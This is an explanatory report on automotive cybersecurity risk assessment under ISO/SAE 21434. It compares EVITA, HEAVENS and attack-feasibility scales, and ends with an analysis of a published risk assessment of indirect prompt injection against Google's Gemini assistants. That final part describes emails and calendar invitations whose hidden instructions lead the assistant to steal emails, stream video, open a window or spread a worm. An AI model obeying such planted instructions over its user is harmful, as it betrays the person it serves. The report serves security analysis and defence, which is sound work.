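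By contrast, if an attacker must complete all the steps in a path, EVITA gives the combination the rating of its least feasible step, because the attack fails if that step fails.

### Determining the risk value

The risk value combines the impact and feasibility ratings into a whole number from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest). Companies can use a formula or a matrix. *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide from the testing and certification company UL, multiplies the two ratings. The table shows the standard's example matrix, as Marques and colleagues reproduce it, with the HEAVENS 2.0 values in brackets.

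| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 (3) | 3 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 (5) |
| Major | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) | 4 (5) |
| Moderate | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| Negligible | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) |

In the standard's headlamp example, a forged switching command has a severe impact and medium feasibility, which gives a risk of 4. Flooding the bus so that the lamps stay dipped has a moderate impact and low feasibility, which gives a risk of 2. The standard's matrix assigns a risk of 1 to any attack with negligible impact, however easy the attack is.

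The HEAVENS 2.0 risk matrix is one point higher than the standard's example matrix in 11 of the 16 cells and never lower. For the truck, Lautenbach and colleagues obtain a risk of 5 for a forged signal, 5 for altered software and 3 for altered settings. The same ratings in the standard's matrix give 4, 4 and 2. Lautenbach and colleagues regard values of 1 and 2 as acceptable in most cases, so the attack on the settings would need a countermeasure under HEAVENS 2.0 but might need none under the standard's matrix, even though the ratings for harm and difficulty are the same. Comparing risk values from two companies therefore requires checking which matrix each one used.

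Practice also varies when one threat causes several kinds of damage. Lautenbach and colleagues use the highest impact, while Abouelnaga and Jakobs give each damage scenario its own risk value. In the truck example, Lautenbach and colleagues rate only the needless slowing. Altered settings could also let the truck exceed the limit, and if that harm were severe, the risk would rise from 3 to 4.

### Deciding on treatment

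Engineers can treat a risk in four ways. They can avoid it by removing its source, which may mean giving up the feature. They can reduce it with a protective measure in the design, in production or in the organisation. They can share it by contract, for instance with an insurer, or retain it, accepting it as it is. Lautenbach and colleagues describe reduction as the most common choice. Abuabed and colleagues consider sharing rare in the car industry because so many risks there concern safety.

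For each risk they want to reduce, engineers write a cybersecurity goal, a high-level requirement that states what the design must protect but not how. All three of the truck's rated risks lead to goals. The engine ECU's input signals must be authenticated and protected against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later. The ECU's software must be protected against tampering, and its settings against unauthorised access. Later in development, engineers turn these goals into detailed technical requirements. Abuabed and colleagues add that the team should then repeat the analysis, because a new measure can create new threats. Repeating the analysis also shows the residual risk, the risk that remains with the measure in place.

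A decision to share or retain a risk calls for a different document, the cybersecurity claim. It explains why the risk is acceptable, which assumptions this depends on, and when the engineers must reconsider. If they retain a risk because they believe that a gateway blocks outside messages, the claim records that the decision must be reviewed when the gateway changes. Lautenbach and colleagues require a claim for every retained risk, whereas Breier and Hou describe one as necessary only when the decision to retain the risk rests on assumptions. The truck example needs no claims because the decision for every risk was to reduce it.

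A scoring error can make retaining a risk look safer than it is. In a lane-keeping example, Abuabed and colleagues retained one risk, that a connected component could obtain more information than it should, because its risk level was low. They recorded an impact score of 0, but they had given the threat a financial rating of 10, which their formula multiplies by 10, so the score should have been 100. That would have raised the risk from low to medium on their scale. They describe these ratings as approximate, and the example was only a demonstration. In a real project, a reviewer who checked the reasons for retaining the risk could have caught the error.

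Risk treatment can also come too late. Packt's handbook chapter *The fundamentals of performing an effective TARA* warns that teams often spend so long on the analysis that they have no time left in the project schedule for the countermeasures.

### EVITA and HEAVENS compared

Abouelnaga and Jakobs applied both EVITA and HEAVENS 2.0 to a car's speed limit function. Unlike the truck's function, it also receives speed limit messages from roadside equipment and other vehicles.

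EVITA starts with the attacker's motives. For example, someone might send false limits to slow the cars behind, or a competitor might want to ruin a manufacturer's reputation. HEAVENS starts with the data flow diagram and the STRIDE checklist. ISO/SAE 21434 is closer to HEAVENS because, as UL explains, it leaves out the attacker's motivation and focuses on what is technically possible.

The two methods also report risk differently. EVITA rates the severity of four kinds of harm separately, from 0 to 4. For false speed limits, Abouelnaga and Jakobs chose 2 for safety, 2 for financial harm, 4 for operational harm and 0 for privacy. EVITA also rates controllability, which is how well a driver could still prevent an accident, and they judged that a sensible driver could prevent one. EVITA's risk levels run from R0 to R7, plus R7+ for safety hazards that are unlikely to be acceptable. The most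 feasible attack method, influencing the roadside equipment, was rated R5 for safety, R4 for financial harm and R6 for operational harm. HEAVENS 2.0 combined all the harm into a single "major" rating and gave the forged signal a risk of 5.

The EVITA result shows that lost confidence in the system contributes more to the risk than injuries do. The HEAVENS result doesn't show this, but engineers can rank that result directly against other risks. EVITA's scales don't match those of ISO/SAE 21434, which has four levels each for impact and feasibility and five risk values. HEAVENS 2.0 does match them, but doesn't measure controllability.

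EVITA rates road users' financial losses by amount, with about €1,000 counted as heavy, while HEAVENS rates a loss by how well the organisation concerned could bear it. Abouelnaga and Jakobs consider the HEAVENS approach more practical, because €100,000 is trivial for one organisation and ruinous for another. They compared the methods on a single function and did the ratings themselves, so their comparison shows how the methods differ but not which one rates more accurately.

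### How well the claimed strengths hold up

Lautenbach and colleagues value separating what an attacker does from the harm that follows. If somebody discovers an easier way to alter the engine ECU's software, analysts can revise the feasibility rating without changing the impact rating. The truck's attack tree is a small example of the benefit, because the branches for altered software and settings fit both damage scenarios and analysts need to draw them only once. But Lautenbach and colleagues did not test whether this separation leads to better assessments.

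Marques and colleagues unintentionally provide some evidence of what happens without the separation. They rated the headlamp attacks with a public catalogue that lists a typical severity for each attack technique, whatever its target. They gave the forged switching command a risk of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. They attribute the difference to their feasibility calculation, but their matrix gives 4 for the same feasibility if the severity is one level higher. Their result is lower because they used the usual severity of a Bluetooth attack instead of the severity of hitting a tree at night.

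Another claimed strength is that engineers can trace every requirement back to a harm. Packt tells analysts to link assets, damage scenarios, threats and attack paths to one another, and Ebrahimi and colleagues say a suitable method must provide traceability. In the truck example, engineers can trace the requirement for authenticated signals to the threat of a forged signal, and from there to the harm that the truck could slow down for no reason.

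Following the steps doesn't guarantee this. Abuabed and colleagues list five requirements for the five lane-keeping risks they want to reduce, but they don't state which requirement addresses which risk. Two of the requirements are also nearly identical. Bühl, citing Tuma and Widman, reports that most companies still keep their TARAs in spreadsheets, where the link between a weakness and its consequences may exist only in somebody's memory. This is also a sales argument, because Bühl's employer, itemis, sells software that stores these links.

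The third benefit, a vocabulary that carmakers and suppliers share, is a stated aim of ISO/SAE 21434. There is evidence that the standard's terms have spread. HEAVENS 2.0 uses them in place of its own, so that "threat level", for example, became "attack feasibility rating". But Grimm and colleagues found that most companies use their own adaptations of the method, and that keeping results consistent between organisations, and even within one, remained a problem. They drew on their own project work and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They also knew of no common format for exchanging a TARA, though Bühl has since been helping to standardise one called openXSAM.

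Even with a common format, companies would have to decide what to put in it. A carmaker can hardly assess a vehicle without details of its suppliers' parts, but a TARA is sensitive because it describes how to attack the product. Grimm and colleagues report that customers and suppliers usually share as little as possible. They propose that the contract specify what information each side provides and, if they exchange results, which method they use to produce them.

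## How is attack feasibility rated, and do the ratings hold up?

Lautenbach and colleagues' shortcut for the truck has only two possible results. Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example approaches for a full feasibility rating, and they can produce very different results for the same attack.

### The three approaches in Annex G

The most detailed approach, "attack potential", measures the effort an attack takes. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Analysts pick a level for each of five factors and add up the corresponding points. More points mean a harder attack and therefore lower feasibility. The table gives the example values as Breier and Hou reproduce them.

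| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), up to 1 week (1), up to 1 month (4), up to 6 months (17), more than 6 months (19) |
| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
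| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |
| **Feasibility by sum** | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 and over very low |

*In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) defines elapsed time to include finding a weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity describes the attacker's access to the target, including how long it lasts and whether it has to be physical. For example, an attack might take an expert (6) up to a month (4) with specialised equipment (4), unlimited access (0) and only public information (0). These scores add up to 14, so the feasibility is medium.

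The points rise unevenly. An attack that takes slightly more than a month gets 13 more points for elapsed time than one that takes slightly less, which can be enough to move a rating from high to very low. The bands also differ in width. The high band covers 14 possible sums, the medium band six and the low band five. In the version of the ISO/IEC 18045 scale in Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 0–9 and 10–13 points are separate bands. ISO/SAE 21434 has one level fewer, and its high band covers both.

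The second approach borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws. It multiplies four numbers to obtain the exploitability, E:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V stands for the attack vector (the kind of access the attacker needs), C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges the attacker must already have, and U for whether a user must act for the attack to work. A larger E means an easier attack. The maximum E is 3.89 for an attack over a network, 2.84 from an adjacent network, 2.52 with local access and 0.91 with physical access. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility.

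The third approach uses only the attack vector. A network attack gets a high rating, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. Analysts can use it before they know much about the design, but it ignores everything else that makes an attack easy or hard.

### Why physical attacks always look unlikely

Breier and Hou examined how the three approaches treat attacks on hardware. The attack-vector approach rates every path that requires physical access as very low by definition. The CVSS formula always gives these paths the same rating. V is 0.20 for physical access, and the other three numbers multiply to at most 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556, so E cannot exceed 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, which is below the 1.05 limit for that rating. A typical hardware attack has high complexity, which lowers E to 0.52.

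As a result, a key that anyone can read through an open debug port gets the same feasibility rating as a key inside a security chip that specialists have tested, even if every car of the model shares the exposed key. In the standard's example matrix, no attack with very low feasibility has a risk above 2, and Breier and Hou say from experience that companies commonly act on risks of 3 or more. When they tried the approaches on a representative gateway ECU of their own design, both of the simpler ones gave all seven physical attack paths a risk of 1 or 2. A company with that threshold would have required no countermeasures for these paths, including the one through the open port.

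Physical access is an obstacle for a stranger who has to remove an ECU from a parked car, work on it and put it back unnoticed, but not for the owner, who may want to defeat a speed limiter, or for someone working on a spare unit. The attack-vector approach cannot distinguish between these attackers, and neither can CVSS for physical attack paths.

### One attack, four ratings

Attack potential can distinguish them, but the result depends heavily on which attacker the analysts assume. Breier and Hou rated four hardware attacks on chips without specific protection, both for the first person to develop each attack and for a "follower" who works from a published procedure. They also varied the attacker's access, rating the window of opportunity as unlimited (0 points) for someone with their own unit, moderate (4) for a workshop, and difficult (10) for an unauthorised stranger.

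| Attack | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower, workshop | Follower, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the supply voltage during an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Recovering a key from a chip's power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
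| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack receives all four possible ratings, although the chip is the same in every column. Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from elapsed time, which is up to six months for the first attacker (17 points) and up to a week for the follower (1 point). If the impact is major, the risk value in the standard's example matrix ranges from 1 to 4.

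Each of these ratings can be right for its assumed attacker, but a reader who sees "very low" in a finished TARA can't tell which attacker the analysts assumed, or whether anyone has published the method since. Smart card evaluators deal with this by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction. For a car that may stay on the road for well over a decade, it seems more sensible to assume an attacker who repeats a known method, because a method that is secret at launch may well become public while the cars are still in use.

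An attack can also come to require less knowledge without any change to the car. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026) found that removing the need for inside knowledge cut 13 points from one attack's score and raised its feasibility rating from low to high.

AI may also make the ratings for expertise and time outdated. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had not planted an attack path. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The test did not involve a car, but an analyst who gave an attack 6 points because it needed an expert may have assumed a human expert.

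### No credit without evidence

An architecture diagram doesn't show how long it would take to defeat a particular chip. Analysts who enter "up to six months" are claiming that the chip resists attack, whether or not anyone has tested it. Breier and Hou propose that, until there is evidence for such a claim, analysts should rate the attack as if the chip had no specific protection. They would also assume that the attacker is a follower with the widest access any relevant attacker could have.

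The evidence required depends on the harm and on how far a successful attack reaches. If the harm is minor and confined to one car, a written argument is enough. If the harm is major or severe but confined to one car, the company needs a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or an outside laboratory. If that harm could spread to other cars, or if the attack defeats a check that other protections depend on, the company needs test results that its own analysts can review. A published attack on a similar component also raises the requirement from a summary to test results.

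In the example gateway, a security chip holds keys unique to each car. The supplier provides a summary of an evaluation that covers the chip's encryption as the car uses it. This evidence supports a sum of 27, very low feasibility and a risk of 2. Without it, the same attack would get 8 points, high feasibility and a risk of 5. A supplier's statement that the chip contains countermeasures would not change that result. Breier and Hou cite published tests in which a simple error check failed to protect a cipher against laser faults, because a laser tends to flip several neighbouring bits at once. Secrecy about the design adds no points either, unless evidence shows that an attacker could not work out the details from a spare unit.

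Under this rule, even a well-protected chip looks dangerous until somebody pays for an evaluation, and a small supplier may struggle to provide one. Companies can sometimes avoid the expense by redesigning. In the gateway example, the ECU no longer stores the diagnostic secret shared by all cars, so nobody has to prove that the chip protects it.

Breier and Hou published the rule for hardware. They derived its default points from published attacks and limit them to non-invasive attacks on genuine ECUs. Other problems, such as false signals sent to a sensor, need their own interpretation. Breier and Hou haven't measured whether independent teams reach the same results with the rule. The ten published attacks they used all succeeded, so they could check only whether the method misses attacks, not whether it demands too much evidence. The argument against crediting untested resistance would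 apply equally to software or a learned component, but the points would not carry over, and someone would have to work out what counts as adequate evidence there.

### Do different methods and teams agree?

In 2021, Powley of Coventry University evaluated the draft standard and found that the three approaches in Annex G are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, so a company could base decisions on misleading ratings. Costantino and colleagues report this finding and call for research into which approach comes closest to real attacks in each field. In *PSP Framework* (2023), Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues question whether feasibility models from information technology suit cars at all.

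Practitioners have also criticised attack potential. Breier and Hou cite a 2022 paper in which Greiner and colleagues reported, from a supplier's perspective, that it gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality. They singled out the window of opportunity, which analysts understand in very different ways, and proposed modified scales. Kamtam and colleagues (2025) found that this factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones, and they estimate it by simulation instead of expert judgement. The complaint is serious because this factor alone moves the electromagnetic attack's rating from high to low.

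Some companies use the older HEAVENS scale instead of Annex G's points. It gives each factor 0 to 3 points and leaves out elapsed time. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting of exida, which assesses companies against the standard, compared the two scales in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*. To do so, they assumed that elapsed time is worth half the combined points of the other four factors. They report that the scales give the same feasibility level for 189 of the 256 possible combinations, and that HEAVENS gives a higher level for 55 and a lower one for 12. They also report that the scales never differ by more than one level.

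The paper's own tables contradict this result. For example, an attack that requires an expert (6), confidential knowledge (7), an easy window of opportunity (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 18 points. Elapsed time adds another 9, and the total of 27 means very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives the same attack 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, which Röttgermann and colleagues translate as medium, two levels higher. Their count of matches should be checked before anyone relies on it.

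Another problem is that HEAVENS assumes elapsed time matters less than the other factors. Röttgermann and colleagues agree, and they count it as an advantage that analysts can't set time separately. But in Breier and Hou's electromagnetic example, the first attacker and someone who repeats the attack with the same access differ only in the time they need. HEAVENS would give both the same rating, so the TARA would not reflect the attack's publication.

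Even the points for elapsed time differ between publications. Breier and Hou give 17 points for an attack that takes up to six months, and so does *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023). Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10, following ISO/IEC 18045, while Röttgermann and colleagues give 4 in a table they attribute to ISO/SAE 21434. With these values, the first electromagnetic attacker would score 27, 20 or 14, for a feasibility rating of very low, low or medium.

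Companies may also use their own scale. Costantino and colleagues applied attack potential to an electric window and gave each factor 1 to 4 points. The lowest possible sum is 5, and their high band also ends at 5, so an attack can rate high only if it is as easy as possible on every factor. Assigning Annex G's points to the levels they chose lowers two of their four attack path ratings from low to very low.

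Decisions that draw on feasibility ratings vary as well. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci note in *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434* that neither the standard nor the United Nations regulation sets a threshold for acting on a risk.

More of this evidence concerns the scales than the people who use them. Röttgermann and colleagues compared formulas and expect different experts to choose different inputs, which no point system can prevent. A better test would be to have several teams rate the same ECU and compare their ratings. Breier and Hou list such a study as future work.

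### Expert judgement, assurance levels and targets

One response to these criticisms is to accept that ratings are subjective and try to show how subjective they are. In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) found that six of the seven steps they examined depend on expert opinion. Their revised method, meant for cars that largely drive themselves, adds an "objectivity index" to impact and feasibility. The index is the average of four scores between 0 and 1 that the experts give themselves for how certain they are, whether other groups reviewed the work, whether they used measurable data or automated tools, and how impartial they are.

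Unlike an ordinary risk value, the index separates a guess from a measurement. But the experts who made the rating also judge their own objectivity, so a confident team with a wrong answer would raise its own score. Benyahya and colleagues also prioritize risks with a high index, alongside high impact and easy attacks. A dangerous attack can therefore move down the list because the experts are unsure about it, whereas Breier and Hou's rule would move it up for the same lack of evidence. Breier and Hou's rule seems safer for deciding what to investigate next.

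Benyahya and colleagues also change the feasibility scale. They score each factor from 0 to 3 and add a sixth factor for the car's level of automation, because a driver or remote operator may be able to limit the harm. This removes the sudden jump in points for elapsed time, but it adds another scale whose results companies cannot compare directly with Annex G's.

Another response is to control how carefully engineers work. Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 describes four cybersecurity assurance levels, from CAL1 to CAL4. Engineers assign a level to each cybersecurity goal, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit it (Wooderson, 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). They develop each ECU to the highest level among its requirements. Higher levels call for broader and deeper work, such as more thorough penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

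More thorough work should produce better evidence about how hard an attack is. However, Annex E's example sets the CAL from the impact and the attack vector, so it has the same weakness as the simpler feasibility approaches. Physical attacks get CAL1 if the impact is moderate or major and CAL2 if it is severe, the lowest level available in each case. Under this example, physical attacks therefore require the least rigour, even though nobody has tested their very low feasibility ratings.

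The group responsible for the standard has been working on further guidance, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, since November 2022. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft with three assurance levels (Basic, Intermediate and Advanced) in place of four. The level affects which activities engineers carry out, how deeply and formally they do them, and how independent the people involved must be. According to Wooderson, it is still hard to apply one definition of each level to carmakers and the various tiers of suppliers, because they do different work.

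The draft also introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the rating an attack should have once protective measures are in place. A carmaker could tell a supplier that the feasibility of a certain attack must be "low or below", instead of prescribing a particular measure. The concept appears in an informative annex, so companies would not have to use it.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475 was late. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated July 2026 in its catalogue (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026). In October 2026, Breier and Hou still described it as under publication.

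For a target to be clear, a contract would also have to name the attacker and the scale. For the electromagnetic attack, a supplier could claim to meet "low or below" without adding any protection, by assuming either a first attacker (27 points) or a stranger with a difficult window (21). An owner with the published procedure would still score only 11 points, which is high feasibility. Breier and Hou suggest using their evidence levels alongside the target to settle whether the supplier may document that it has met the target or must demonstrate it by testing.

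### When every attack arrives over a network

The attack-vector approach has the opposite problem with remote attacks, because it rates every network attack high. If attackers can reach a system only over a network, as with an assistant that reads email and web pages, every attack path gets the same feasibility rating and the risks are ranked by impact alone. An attack that works at the first attempt is rated the same as one that takes weeks of trial and error. A countermeasure that makes attacks much harder but leaves the network route open doesn't change the rating, so repeating the analysis would show no reduction in residual risk from the added difficulty.

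CVSS can distinguish between network attacks to some extent. Changing attack complexity from low to high lowers the maximum exploitability value, E, from 3.89 to 2.22. The user interaction metric is harder to apply to an agent. If a user asks for a summary of their inbox and the agent reads a hidden instruction, analysts could disagree about whether the request is an action the attack needs or normal use of the product.

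Attack potential uses more factors, but its high-feasibility band is so wide that attacks of very different difficulty can get the same rating. An attack that needs only public information and standard equipment scores 11 if it takes an expert (6) up to a month (4) with an easy window of opportunity (1). It scores 0 if a layman with unlimited access can complete it in a day. Both are rated high, although far more people could carry out the second. Nassi and colleagues used a modified scale to assess the Gemini assistants.

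## What did researchers find when they applied the workflow to Google's Gemini assistants?

Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach published their TARA of Google's Gemini assistants in August 2025. They examined the Gemini web application, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, and considered only indirect prompt injection through emails, calendar invitations and shared files. They rated ten of 14 attack scenarios as high risk or worse, and estimated that a set of mitigations would lower all 14 to medium or below. Working demonstrations support most of the attacks. There is much less evidence for the estimated effect of the mitigations, and later attacks have cast doubt on it.

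### Assets and the assumed attacker

The procedure has four steps. First, analysts list the user's assets and describe the attacker. Second, they identify threats and rate their impact and likelihood (the study's word for attack feasibility). Third, they look up each risk in a matrix. Fourth, they choose mitigations and rate the likelihood again to find the residual risk.

The person at risk is a private individual who uses an assistant to read email, arrange meetings and control household appliances. An asset is anything that matters to this person's safety, security or privacy. Nassi and colleagues list four kinds:

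- personal data the assistant can read, such as emails, photos, contacts and files
- applications the assistant can open, such as a web browser
- the user's "mode and mood", meaning their current location, appearance and voice, and their state of mind
- devices, including the phone itself and connected appliances such as a motorised window

This list follows the automotive practice of putting the affected person first. It includes a browser because an attacker can use one to send data out. It also includes the user's state of mind, which has no obvious counterpart in a headlamp TARA, because an attacker who controls what an assistant says can frighten or mislead its user.

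Like EVITA, the Gemini study describes attackers' motives. A burglar might want a window open, a spouse or employer might want to know where the user is, and an obsessive fan might want live video. Others might want to send advertising or read the user's data. These motives help generate scenarios but don't affect the scores.

The assumed attacker knows the victim's email address, can send an email or invitation, and is not an expert in attacking AI models. The victim then has to ask the assistant about upcoming meetings or new emails, which causes it to read what the attacker sent. Because many people do this several times a day, Nassi and colleagues call it a "½-click" attack, halfway between one that needs a click and one that needs nothing from the victim.

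Calendar settings can hinder an attack. A user can have Google Calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. The researchers expect most people to keep the default setting, and point out that an attacker who is a spouse, colleague or former friend would count as a known sender. These are reasonable assumptions about users, but the study includes no data on how many people use each setting.

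### Five threat classes and 14 scenarios

Gemini's assistants have a central model, the orchestrator, which plans tasks and calls specialised agents for email, the calendar, the home and the phone's own functions. Google had already built in two barriers. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private, so the orchestrator received only its output. But an attack could still use that output. If the calendar agent returned a meeting title that contained instructions, they reached the orchestrator and could influence which agent it called later.

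The study sorts the scenarios into five classes by how far the attack gets. Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation, while long-term memory poisoning also affects later ones. In tool misuse, the agent that read the attacker's text carries out the harmful action with its own tools. Automatic agent invocation brings in a different agent, such as the one that controls the home. Automatic app invocation opens other apps on an Android phone. All the later classes start with context poisoning.

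| Class | Scenario | Impact | Risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive or distressing replies | Moderate | High | Low |
| | Spam | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Minor | Medium | Very low |
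| Automatic agent invocation | Opening a window | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| | Turning on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| | Switching lights on or off | Moderate | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file to the phone | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| | Finding the user's location | Moderate | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Critical | Medium |
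| | Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Critical | Medium |

The abstract describes all 14 threats as demonstrated, but the evidence varies. The researchers opened a real window, switched on a boiler and started a video call through a calendar invitation. For disinformation, they relied on another researcher's published attack on Gemini's memory. They argued that phishing would work because they had already made the assistant recommend a link to a web page. The worm, one of the four critical risks, is an extension of the email data theft they had carried out, but they did not release one.

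The thefts they demonstrated were also smaller than the ratings might suggest. One leaked the titles of six meetings, and the other leaked the subject line of an email. Rating email theft as critical is still defensible, because a TARA should cover what an attacker could achieve, not only what researchers chose to do. But readers should know which parts of the table describe experiments and which describe likely next steps.

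### What the study changed

The researchers kept the standard's basic structure, with separate ratings for harm and difficulty, but replaced most of its scales.

| | ISO/SAE 21434 | Gemini study |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Four levels, from negligible to severe | Five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe, critical |
| Difficulty of an attack | Five factors in the attack-potential approach | The same five, plus user interaction |
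| Combining the factors | A sum of unevenly spaced points, where more means harder | An average of scores from 0 to 3, where more means easier |
| Risk | Values from 1 to 5 | Six levels, from very low to critical |

"Severe" is the highest impact rating in the automotive standard but the second highest in the Gemini study, so comparing the two sets of ratings by name would be misleading.

Nassi and colleagues keep the four kinds of harm but use "safety" more broadly than ISO/SAE 21434 does. They also count distress from an abusive reply, which they rate moderate, and the danger from a burglar entering through an opened window, which they rate severe. The injury classes of ISO 26262 would be little help in rating either.

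A scenario's overall impact is normally the highest of its four ratings. The window scenario shows why the separate ratings are worth keeping. Its safety impact is severe, but its overall impact is critical because somebody could invade the user's privacy by photographing them at home through the open window. Without the critical privacy rating, the risk would fall from critical to very high.

User interaction is a sensible addition because nearly every Gemini scenario needs the user to ask for something, whereas a forged brake command in a car does not depend on a conversation with the driver. A frequent request is much less of an obstacle than an unusual one. The Gemini scale therefore gives 2 points for an everyday request and 0 if the victim has to do a lot, such as entering personal details on a website.

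A drawback of averaging is that it gives every factor the same weight. An attack that took several months to prepare, but was as easy as possible in every other way, would score (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 3) ÷ 6 = 2.5, which counts as very likely. The same attack would rate medium under the standard's attack-potential points because they give preparation time much more weight. The study does not test which weighting better predicts what attackers do.

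### How the likelihood scores work

Nassi and colleagues give 13 of the 14 scenarios identical likelihood scores. The attacker needs only standard equipment, such as a laptop (3), and the skill of a computing graduate (2). The window of opportunity is unlimited (3), the attack takes less than a day to prepare (3), and it relies on a request that users make often (2). The knowledge score is 2 because the attacker must know the victim's email address. The remaining scenario, phishing, differs only in its user interaction score, because the victim also has to hand over the information.

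| Factor | Most attacks | Phishing | Attacks on the defended assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Implementation time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Likely | Unlikely |

Because the scores barely differ, impact almost entirely determines the ranking of the undefended risks. Of the six factors, only the sixth separates any scenario from the rest, and it separates just one. The attack-vector approach produces nearly the same outcome.

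Some of the attacks probably differ in difficulty. Making an assistant say something rude takes one step. A worm has to extract the victim's contacts, send them to a server, produce new emails and then succeed again with each recipient, yet both attacks score 2.5. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Yair's account of a later project, mentions that the 2025 team tried and failed to make Gemini save information permanently to its long-term memory, apparently because Google checked that function more strictly. The disinformation scenario depends on that function but is still rated very likely. Another researcher had shown that the memory attack was possible, but the team's failure suggests that it was harder than the others.

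None of the six factors measures how often the model follows the hidden instruction. An attack that works nine times in ten would get the same score as one that works once in a hundred, if both needed the same skill, time and equipment.

The ratings also leave out scale, even though Nassi and colleagues list the negligible effort of reaching more victims as a defining property of these attacks. An attacker only has to send more invitations, but the impact rating covers a single user, so the worm has the same critical privacy impact as the theft of one person's emails. In their hardware method, Breier and Hou consider whether a successful attack could spread to other cars, and a similar criterion would have separated these two scenarios.

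### Checking the results

In the risk matrix, four scenarios are critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14 (71%) are therefore high or worse, although the abstract gives 73%.

The discrepancy probably arises because the results table lists video streaming twice, once for a calendar invitation and once for an email. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%. The abstract of a talk that Nassi and colleagues gave at the CODE BLUE conference also refers to 15 exploits and 73%. The discrepancy is harmless, but it shows how much the figure depends on how analysts separate scenarios. Treating the boiler and the lights as one household scenario would give nine of 13, or 69%. So the percentage describes the researchers' list and doesn't estimate how dangerous the assistants are overall.

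Disinformation also has two ratings. The text gives it a minor safety impact, while the table gives it a negligible impact in every category. With a minor impact, its risk would be medium, like spam's, and no scenario would have a low risk. The share of high risks would stay the same.

A similar slip could have a larger effect. In the table, downloading a file has a moderate safety impact but a minor overall impact. In the other 13 scenarios, the overall impact equals the highest of the four ratings. If the same rule applied here, the risk would rise from medium to high, and 11 of 14 scenarios, or 79%, would be high or worse. The seriousness of a download depends on whether the file is malware, and the researchers give no reasons for these ratings, so a reader can't tell which entry is wrong.

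These corrections don't change the general conclusion that most of the scenarios are serious, but they show why a TARA needs a written reason for every rating. The phishing entry includes one, so readers can dispute the rating. The financial impact is rated only moderate because card payments above $200 typically require a PIN in many countries. That reasoning is fair for stolen card numbers but not for stolen passwords, which the scenario also includes.

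### The residual ratings

For the second round, Nassi and colleagues assume a combination of five mitigations:

- Context isolation keeps one agent's context away from the others.
- Chaining prevention stops agents from starting other agents, and asks the user to confirm any further tool call within a single step.
- Input and output validation uses fixed rules to look for suspicious text, such as offensive language.
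- Control flow integrity restricts what the assistant may do after it has read outside material, for example by blocking changes to its long-term memory.
- A/B testing runs a request with and without the outside material, and asks the user to confirm if the results differ.

The researchers excluded a countdown before each action because it would rely on the user to stop the attack. They also recommended notifications and an undo button, but didn't count them because they work only after the harm has begun. An undo button that closes the window again might justify a lower impact rating, but they reassessed only likelihood.

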